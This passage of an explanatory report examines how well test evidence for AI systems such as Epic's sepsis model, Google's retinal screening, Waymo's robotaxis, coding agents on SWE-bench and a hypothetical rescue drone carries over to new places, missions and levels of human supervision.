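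The new hospital may not account for the whole drop. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis and its onset differently. The Michigan study therefore differed from Epic's tests in both its patients and what counted as success, and the two AUCs aren't enough to tell how much each difference mattered.

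A later study separates them better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and applied one definition of sepsis throughout. It calculated scores from the original model in the background. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version has fixed coefficients, so all four systems ran the same model. Its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study periods differed somewhat between sites, but most of that spread presumably comes from differences in the patients and in how each hospital works.

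Epic had meanwhile released a second version, in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. All four health systems did so before using it:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
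| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but it was tested only with local tuning, so how much the tuning contributed is unknown. The sites also still needed very different alert thresholds. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital therefore can't safely adopt a threshold just because another hospital has validated it.

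MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon and the model had separated the patients equally well, about half of the flagged patients would have had sepsis instead of a fifth. Doctors at two hospitals could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the alerts are worth their time, even if the model is equally good at both.

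Wong and colleagues suspect that the model recognises sepsis more easily when it begins before admission. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60% to 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% at the other two sites. A hospital could check this proportion before buying the software. A low proportion would be a useful warning, but four sites are too few to predict how well the model would perform.

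The published accuracy also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis within that time. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan, where laboratory results evidently arrived later in the illness. If they count as misses, the proportion caught falls from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The figures for the remaining patients may also be somewhat too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

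By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis prediction model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version have given AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because the results vary so widely, a hospital that has not yet tested the model on its own patients would learn little from the average.

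### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

Unlike the sepsis model, Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, kept most of its accuracy when it was moved, but it had a different problem. In a test on existing photographs from Thailand, the system had found 96.9% of moderate or worse cases and correctly cleared 95.6% of the other patients.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used it. The system accepted only photographs above a certain quality, which the clinics had trouble producing with their limited resources. A test on existing photographs can easily miss this problem because it doesn't show what a nurse does when the system rejects a picture.

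A separate trial screened 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with retina specialists checking every image as a safeguard. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The system's diagnoses therefore remained quite accurate after the move to working clinics. But 31.5% of patients were referred, for reasons that included unusable photographs and poor eyesight as well as signs of disease.

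The largest follow-up comes from Tamil Nadu in India, where the system had screened about 600,000 patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared the system's grades with those of ophthalmologists for a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Among patients with usable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classed 96.4% of the rest as not severe. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough to send those patients to a specialist.

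However, the system rejected 20.9% of the photographs, whereas the ophthalmologists found only 13.1% ungradable. Among patients over 60, it rejected about a third. A rejected photograph also meant a referral, so a clinic with many elderly patients would refer many people to a specialist without learning anything about their eyes. An approving body that looked only at the 97.0% would miss most of what that clinic needed to know.

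Google employees co-wrote all of these studies, but the ophthalmologists' grading gave the Indian study an outside standard. The sample included only images on which three graders reached agreement, which probably excluded some of the hardest. Three of the training datasets also came from Indian hospitals, so Tamil Nadu was not an entirely new environment. The results are good evidence for similar clinics with similar cameras. Field workers who use handheld cameras without dilating the pupil may get about 20% fewer gradable images, according to earlier research cited in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. They would have to count rejected images themselves.

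### Forecasting the loss from other models

In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a set of benchmarks for measuring such losses. The test data come from, for example, hospitals or wildlife cameras that are absent from the training data. Models with standard training did markedly worse in the unfamiliar places, and the training methods then available for closing the gap mostly failed to do so.

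The same year, Miller and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the loss was often predictable. They plotted many models' accuracy in a familiar setting against their accuracy in a new one. After they rescaled the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. The models did worse in the new setting but kept roughly the same ranking. Where this pattern holds, an authority that has tested several earlier models in both settings can estimate another model's accuracy in the new setting from its accuracy in the familiar one.

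The relation doesn't always hold. It was much weaker for tissue slides from a new hospital, one of the WILDS tasks, and Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which models that did better in the familiar setting did worse in the new one. Results from the familiar setting can't show whether the relation will hold in a new one. Someone has to test at least a few models there first, which requires local data.

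### Driverless cars in new cities

Waymo had carried passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco for years before it opened to the public in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. That autumn, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed school buses stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. The US road safety regulator had already opened an investigation after a similar case in Atlanta. The school district reported further violations after Waymo changed its software, and in December 2025 the company announced a recall.

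School buses were not a new hazard in Austin, since Phoenix has them too. But Austin's buses had cameras that recorded the cars that passed them. The fault may well have existed before anyone outside the company could have noticed it. An operator that wants to expand should therefore be asked which faults could have been detected in its old cities, as well as which were reported.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. They are also hard to apply from one city to another. Waymo publishes its own comparisons with human drivers, but an average over all its miles mostly reflects the cities where it drives most. A city considering a permit needs separate figures for each city where Waymo already operates, preferably with an independent check of which crashes and miles were counted.

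### Whether broad training removes the problem

A developer might object that all this applies only to narrowly trained models. On this view, large modern models learn from such varied data that hardly any place is new to them, so local tests would waste money. The retinal system partly supports the objection, since its diagnoses held up across several countries and many types of camera.

Broad training helps if it makes the system about equally reliable in all the conditions it will meet. If the system fails no more often in fog than in clear air, it doesn't matter how often fog occurs. A developer can demonstrate this reliability only by reporting failure rates for each condition, including the hardest ones that are common at the destination. The size of the training set is weak evidence for it. Epic's training set had 405,000 patient encounters, and D'Amour and colleagues' larger networks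 had much broader initial training but still diverged from one another when the contrast of the photographs changed.

Some of the losses described above would occur even if the model were equally reliable everywhere. Sepsis would still be rarer at one hospital than at another, so a smaller share of its alerts there would be correct. Nurses would still have to decide what to do when the system rejected a patient's photograph.

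A general-purpose model is also harder to transfer if it has no operational design domain (a defined set of operating conditions), because neither the developer nor the buyer can say which parts of a new environment are unfamiliar. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that most AI assessments examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it will operate, and proposes operational design domains for systems such as multimodal models (which handle, for example, both text and images). Broad training seems a good reason to expect a smaller loss, and perhaps to begin local tests with more confidence, but it isn't a reason to skip them.

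### Local evidence for the drone in winter

The mountain rescue service, which wants to fly the woodland drone over snow and rock, could start with its logs of past winter searches. These would show how often the ground was snow, rock or a mixture, how strong the light was and how cold the air was. The service can compare these conditions with the drone's operational design domain and test flights to find out what share of its searches would take place in untested conditions.

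It should do this for each part of the drone. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) recommends that each layer of an aircraft's design have its own operational design domain. Engineers can measure how cold affects the battery without staging a search, because the effect doesn't depend on whether there is anyone to find. The woodland tests of the flight pattern may still count if the drone can hold the same height and speed over a slope. The service can learn very little from the photographs on which the developer tested the detection software, because they don't show people against snow.

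The service needs staged searches for that. Suppose it runs 50 in each of four common conditions, such as snow in bright sun and bare rock under cloud. People other than the developer's staff should choose the hiding places and keep them secret from the operators. If the drone finds 46 of 50 people in one condition, that is the same 92% as in the woodland, but the true rate could still be from about 81% to 98% (an exact 95% confidence interval). Fifty searches can rule out a large drop in the detection rate but not a moderate one. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the people the drone misses.

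The service will probably have to adjust the software's threshold for marking a possible person, as the hospitals did with their sepsis alerts. It should choose the threshold using one group of flights and measure performance on another, because a threshold usually performs better on the flights used to choose it than on new ones. It should also count the marks that the operator rejects. If dark rocks set off ten times as many false marks as tree trunks did, an operator who was reliable in the woodland may start to overlook real people.

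Staged searches don't show how often the drone will be unable to work at all. To measure this, the service can fly it on real winter callouts while the ground teams search as usual and ignore its marks. The total should include every flight the crew cancels or the drone breaks off. If the drone finds 92% of people when it flies but can fly on only two out of three callouts, it will find at most about 61% of them.

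The authority could reasonably extend the approval to the conditions that the service tested if the drone finds nearly as many people in each common winter condition as it did in the woodland, the operators keep up with the marks, and the drone can fly on most callouts. It should write the new list in the restrictive form, so that falling snow, for example, stays off limits until somebody has flown in it. If the results are good over snow but poor over rock, the authority can approve the drone for snow alone, as long as the crew can tell before take-off which kind of ground they will be searching.

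## Giving an approved system a new mission

A new mission changes what the system must achieve, even if it works in the same place and with the same people. The border police might use the rescue drone to look for vehicles in the woods where the volunteers tested it, in the same weather and with an operator confirming each mark. The old tests would then have exactly the same mix of conditions as the new mission, so there would be nothing to reweight, but they measured how well the drone finds people, not vehicles.

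A vehicle is larger than a person, but its driver may have hidden it under a net. Rescuers succeed if they find the missing person within hours, whereas the police succeed only if they reach the vehicle before it drives off. The police also need to distinguish a smuggler's van from a forester's, which was not necessary in the rescue tests.

The third premise of the transfer argument is that the tests measured success at the new task. This is a claim about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A construct is a general attribute, such as reasoning ability, that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from performance on items that depend on it. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of traits such as personality.

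The drone's 184 finds in 200 searches could be evidence that it can find volunteers in that wood, people from the air, or anything of interest from the air. The tests support the first claim well and the last poorly, but the police need the last. Another 1,000 searches for volunteers would narrow the uncertainty around the 92% find rate but would not strengthen that last claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes the same point about AI benchmarks, where more items of the same kind give a more precise estimate for that kind but no more support for a wider generalisation.

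*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to examine construct validity, taken from psychology. Content validity is whether the test tasks cover every important aspect of what is being measured. The police could check this on paper by listing what their mission requires, and would find that no search involved a vehicle, a net or a deadline. Predictive validity is whether the score predicts later performance, which they can check only by collecting results from the new mission.

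### A threshold that suits one mission and not another

Even if the drone's software distinguishes vehicles from their surroundings as well as it distinguishes people, the police could still be wrong to keep its settings. The software scores each object in the image and marks those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it detects more targets but also marks more stumps and woodpiles.

In the following invented figures, each flight passes over one target and 500 other objects. The cost of a flight is

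cost = (chance of missing the target × cost of a miss) + (number of false marks × cost of a false mark)

In the rescue mission, the operator dismisses a false mark within seconds, and the authority considers a missed person as bad as 10,000 false marks. At the border, the operator often can't tell a covered van from a woodpile, so a patrol has to drive out and look. The police consider a missed vehicle as bad as 20 wasted trips. The table measures losses in false marks for the rescuers and in wasted trips for the police.

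| Threshold | Targets marked | False marks per flight | Cost in rescue | Cost at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (approved for rescue) | 92% | 50 | 850 | 51.6 |
| Middle | 80% | 10 | 2,010 | 14 |
| High | 60% | 1 | 4,001 | 9 |

All three rows describe the same software with the same ability. The low threshold is best for the rescuers and worst for the police, for whom it is nearly six times as bad as the high one. If the rescuers copied the police setting, they would miss 40% of people instead of 8%. Neither group could detect the problem from the area under the curve, the accuracy measure that researchers used for the sepsis model, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

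A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false mark is enough to choose between these settings. The low threshold is best if a miss is worse than about 333 false marks, the high one if it is less bad than 45, and the middle one in between. The choice also depends on how often a target is present. Police who considered a missed vehicle as bad as 400 wasted trips should choose the low threshold if every flight passed over a vehicle, but the high one if only one flight in ten did.

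An authority can do this calculation without new flights if the developer kept the score of every object in the old tests, not only the marks, and if the new mission has the same kind of target. The border police have no scores for vehicles, and the equal ability in the example was an assumption.

### Ariane 5

Old evidence can also mislead when the design contains an assumption that held only in the old mission. On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had taken the unit's design, particularly its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well.

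One part of the software aligned the sensors before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature because its launch preparation was different, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

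During those 40 seconds, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

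The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large margin made them safe. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against a trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

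The supplier therefore tested the unit rigorously, in physical conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but never on the new trajectory. It could have simulated that trajectory on the ground by feeding acceleration signals to the unit, which would have exposed the fault. The project had also planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. Engineers later reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the real trajectory.

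In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency conceded that the tests had not been representative enough and promised to simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics. One accident can't show how often reused software fails, since successful reuse doesn't prompt an inquiry. But any Ariane 5 with that software would have failed on that trajectory, and another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have made the launch any safer.

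The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The rescue drone might contain a similar assumption, such as a rule that discards any object longer than 2.5 metres, added because fallen trunks were causing false marks. The rule would help rescuers but hide every car from the police. A developer who reviews the code will find such a rule, but a neural network can learn to do the same from its training photographs without anyone writing a rule. Developers of learned systems therefore have to find some of these assumptions by testing the system on the new mission.

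### Benchmark scores as evidence for real tasks

A general-purpose AI model has no single mission to check its assumptions against. Developers test it on benchmarks and describe the scores as capabilities, such as reasoning or coding, and buyers infer that the model can do their own work. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, so the soundness of that inference depends largely on whether the benchmarks measure what their names suggest.

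Bean and colleagues examined this for 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024 and selected the relevant ones using keywords, an AI model and manual review. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Paper defines what the benchmark is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
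| Paper offers evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Paper compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Benchmark contains complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". The choice of questions can also weaken a benchmark. Some benchmarks reuse a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator, so the questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on such a benchmark would be poor evidence that a model can handle the larger numbers in a company's accounts.

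Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it seems safe to conclude that most benchmark papers give a buyer little help in judging from the score how a system will perform on a real task.

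METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured the size of that step for programming. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the automated tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was usable without changes because of problems such as missing tests and documentation. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task across all 18.

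The sample was small, and the reviewers did not run the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a stronger study. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether an agent has solved each one. METR paid four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. These changes came from five models and covered 95 of the problems. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written which change.

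The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this correction, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI models' changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style, but they also found changes that didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

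METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later ones may do better. The 24-point gap applies to the mission of writing changes that a demanding project accepts at the first attempt. If a programmer will revise every draft, or a firm needs a script to run once, the automated tests may be quite good evidence.

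### From benchmark questions to similar questions

NIST has worked on a narrower part of the problem. In February 2026 it released a statistical framework, summarised in its *New Report*, that distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions they could have been drawn from (generalised accuracy).

A model that answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly, and gives the same answers every time, has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 80%. A buyer with new questions needs to know its generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on the larger population of questions. If the 100 questions are a random sample of that population, the approximate 95% confidence interval for generalised accuracy is 72% to 88%.

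NIST applied the framework to 22 models on three benchmarks. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a buyer who picks the model with the higher score might be picking one that only did better on those particular questions by chance. NIST also used a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. This method gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

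The method also measures differences that don't show up in an average score. Models scored about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table tasks, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A user who asks each question several times and takes the majority answer would presumably gain more on the logic tasks. On a science benchmark, how difficult the models found a question was only weakly related to the difficulty its writers had assigned. An authority that wants hard test cases should therefore not rely only on what people find hard.

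Generalised accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and no formula can determine whether a company's work is similar. Average accuracy also leaves out much that matters in use. Princeton researchers applied twelve measures of reliability to 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and argued in comments to NIST that accuracy is necessary but insufficient. They call their findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

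### Separate approvals or one approval for a capability

An authority could approve each mission separately. US weapons policy tends toward this approach, since a substantially different set of missions can require a new review. TEVV-Athlon, a framework that NIST (2026) announced in August, also lets evaluators tailor their assessment to the application. Approving each mission separately assumes that someone can describe the mission precisely enough to build a test for it, and that users will stick to the description.

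That is realistic for the border drone but much less realistic for an office assistant that receives thousands of kinds of request. The authority would have to define the mission so broadly ("office work") that it amounted to a capability again, or divide it into so many missions that each got only a few test cases. Testing on the mission's own material doesn't guarantee construct validity either. The problems in SWE-bench came from real projects, but the automated tests measured less than the maintainers wanted.

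The alternative is to approve a capability once and add a short test for each mission. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which describes tasks and models on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They then used the answers of 15 models to estimate what level of each demand each model can handle. In their simplified example, a model with the abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with the demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the second demand exceeds the second ability.

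Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict success on individual questions. They report that their predictions were better on new tasks and benchmarks than those of methods that work directly from the text of the questions. Nature has published the work, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. If such predictions prove reliable, an authority could learn much about a new mission before running any tests on it.

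The approach assumes that success in the new mission depends on the abilities in the profile and that the scoring captures what users want. METR's results cast doubt on the second assumption. A profile based on benchmark answers may predict well which code will pass automated tests but not which code a maintainer will accept. Zhou and colleagues leave interactive and subjective evaluations, which would include a maintainer's judgement, to other work.

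The estimated capabilities may also not be real properties of the models. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that when earlier methods extract capabilities from patterns in benchmark scores, the main "capability" is often a stand-in for the model's size. His method treats size as a separate influence and allows for measurement error, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining their scales in advance, but an authority should still ask how the developer arrived at a capability before approving it.

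Much then depends on the short test. The Ariane engineers connected the real guidance unit to the main computer in some tests, but only to check the electrical connection and the exchange of data, neither of which was at fault. A test that exercises what has changed can find a common fault quickly. METR needed only 15 reviews to see that the agent's work was far from ready. But 20 trials have a 36% chance of missing a rarer fault that affects one case in 20.

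Approving a capability seems reasonable for missions where the likely faults are common ones and a rare fault does little harm. Before the mission test, the applicant should write down the result expected from the capability, and people who know the work should judge the output. If the result is clearly worse than expected, the authority should stop counting the old scores and treat the mission as a new application. Secret test data would make the comparison more trustworthy. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests leading models on data contributed by outside experts and hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

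The border police need a separate approval, because the drone's record of detecting people predicts little about how well it detects vehicles. They can reuse the results for battery life and flight control if they fly in the same conditions. For detection, they should ask outsiders to hide vehicles the way smugglers do, then set the threshold according to how serious missed vehicles and false alarms are for them. They should also send out patrols during the tests and count the vehicles that the patrols reach. If the drone finds 90% of vehicles but half of those have gone by the time a patrol arrives, the police reach 45% of all vehicles, and perfect detection would raise that only to 50%.

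## Raising or lowering the level of autonomy

The fourth premise of the transfer argument is that people play the same role in use as in the tests. The county rescue service's plan to remove the operator's confirmation breaks this premise. An owner can also break it by adding a person to a system that ran without one in the tests.

### What autonomy levels describe

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for remotely operated undersea machines. An approving body today is more likely to encounter one of three newer scales. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, covers road vehicles. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers US weapons. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald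 and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

| Scale | Category | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Levels 0 to 2 | Drives, or supervises the car constantly |
| Vehicles | Level 3 | Takes over when the car asks |
| Vehicles | Levels 4 and 5 | Need not supervise or respond |
| Weapons | Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets |
| Weapons | Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an attack on a target that the weapon selected |
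| Weapons | Other autonomous | Activates the weapon |
| AI agents | 1, operator | Directs all the work |
| AI agents | 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent |
| AI agents | 3, consultant | Advises an agent that leads the work |
| AI agents | 4, approver | Approves actions in specified risky situations |
| AI agents | 5, observer | Watches |

All three scales describe a role, not how well anyone or anything performs it. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and tests cannot confirm the level. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs far better technology. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can only do calculations but runs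 unsupervised in the background has more autonomy than a far more capable agent that keeps asking its user for feedback.

The names of the levels can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, and a person has to call on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. An approval "at consultant level" could therefore refer to either arrangement.

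A more serious problem is that a person's role can change while the level stays the same. SAE International classifies a car designed for Level 4 as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. If the company removes the driver, the level is still 4, but the test results no longer describe how the car is used. An approval should therefore state what the person does, what they can see and how long they have to act. The US Department of Defense does at least require commanders to use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

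### Harm with and without a supervisor

If every error that the supervisor misses does harm, then

harm rate = error rate × share of errors the supervisor misses

In an example with invented figures, a farm robot detects and sprays weeds, and a worker watching a screen can stop each spray. In tests with the worker present, the robot sprayed a crop plant by mistake once in 10,000 detections. If the worker stopped 98% of the robot's errors, the robot made about 50 errors in those 10,000 detections. Without the worker, all 50 would do harm, so the harm rate would rise fiftyfold even though the robot's error rate stayed the same.

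| Share of errors the supervisor stops | Errors behind each harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.8% | 500 |

The more errors a supervisor catches, the less we can learn about the system from the harm rate under supervision. If the supervisor catches every error, no harm will be recorded, whatever the system's error rate. Estimates of the unsupervised harm rate are also very sensitive to the supervisor's performance. An applicant who believes that the supervisor stops 98% of errors, when the true figure is 99%, will underestimate the unsupervised harm rate by half.

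The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. The worker will probably notice the robot spraying a whole row of lettuces more readily than spraying a single plant. The errors the worker stopped would then be worse on average than those that got through, and the total damage would rise more than fiftyfold. Uncorrected errors can also lead to further errors. If the worker switched the robot off whenever the light was poor, the tests contain no errors from poor light to count.

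For the county's drone, the relevant errors are false marks. In the invented figures given earlier, it makes 50 per flight at its approved threshold. If the operator, who spends a few seconds on each mark, rejects 49 of the 50, the ground team makes one wasted trip per flight. Without the operator it would make 50, which no team could manage. The county could then switch to the high threshold, which produces one false mark per flight, but the drone would miss about a third of the people it now finds.

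### Recording interventions

These calculations require a record of every intervention as well as the final outcomes. For each intervention, testers have to record what the system was about to do, what the person did and when. They should also record any time the person took over in advance, for instance before a difficult junction, because the system never faced those situations.

An intervention does not prove that the system was about to cause harm, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. In the drone's staged searches, testers know where each volunteer hid, so they can check every rejected mark afterwards. On a road, a good safety driver brakes early, and nobody sees whether the car would have stopped by itself. If the company counts every intervention as a prevented crash, it makes the car look too dangerous, but if it ignores them all, it credits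 the car with the driver's skill.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving by Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. When an operator had taken over, engineers simulated what would have happened if the software had kept control. Of the 47 collisions or lighter contacts in the study, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation, so a count of actual contacts would have missed more than 60% of the total.

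On these figures, removing the operators would have multiplied the number of contacts by about 2.6, far less than the fiftyfold rise in the farm example. One reason is that an operator can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi. The factor also depends on how the simulation, which Waymo's own staff ran, models other people, who might have braked or swerved.

Driving without anyone at the wheel provides more direct evidence. Waymo reported 127 million such miles by September 2025, and nobody has to guess what the car would have done on them without a driver. But people may still be involved. J3016, for example, allows for a remote assistant at Levels 4 and 5, so a city that reads "driverless" in an application should ask how often remote staff help the cars and what happens if the connection fails.

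Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. The crash reports that companies file with the US road safety regulator include collisions that happened but not those that a monitor prevented. A fair comparison of crash rates with and without monitors needs the same streets, hours and software version in both groups. A sensible company removes monitors first on its easiest streets and at its quietest hours, so the crash rate could stay the same even if the monitors had been preventing many crashes.

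The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to evaluate a system with and without human interaction, including cases where the system expects a person to intervene and nobody does. It also calls for testing the transitions between the two. In one example, a driverless ground vehicle pulls over at a construction site and signals for a remote operator to guide it through. A test in which the operator is always available would not show how long the vehicle blocks the road when the operator is busy with another vehicle.

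### Adding a person

It might seem that lowering the autonomy level needs no new evidence, because a second pair of eyes can only help. But a person can also override the system when it is right:

harm rate = (error rate × share of errors the person misses) + (rate of correct outputs × share the person wrongly overrides)

Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors but also overrides 1% of the correct outputs. The harm rate is then 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.4%, which is higher than the 2% rate without the reviewer.

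Experiments suggest this is common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. An owner who adds a reviewer to a system that already outperforms the reviewer therefore has some reason to expect worse results.

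One cause is overreliance, where people accept the system's output without checking it properly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation and gave some of the students an automated aid. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events, although both groups had the gauges in front of them.

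Professionals also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
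| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

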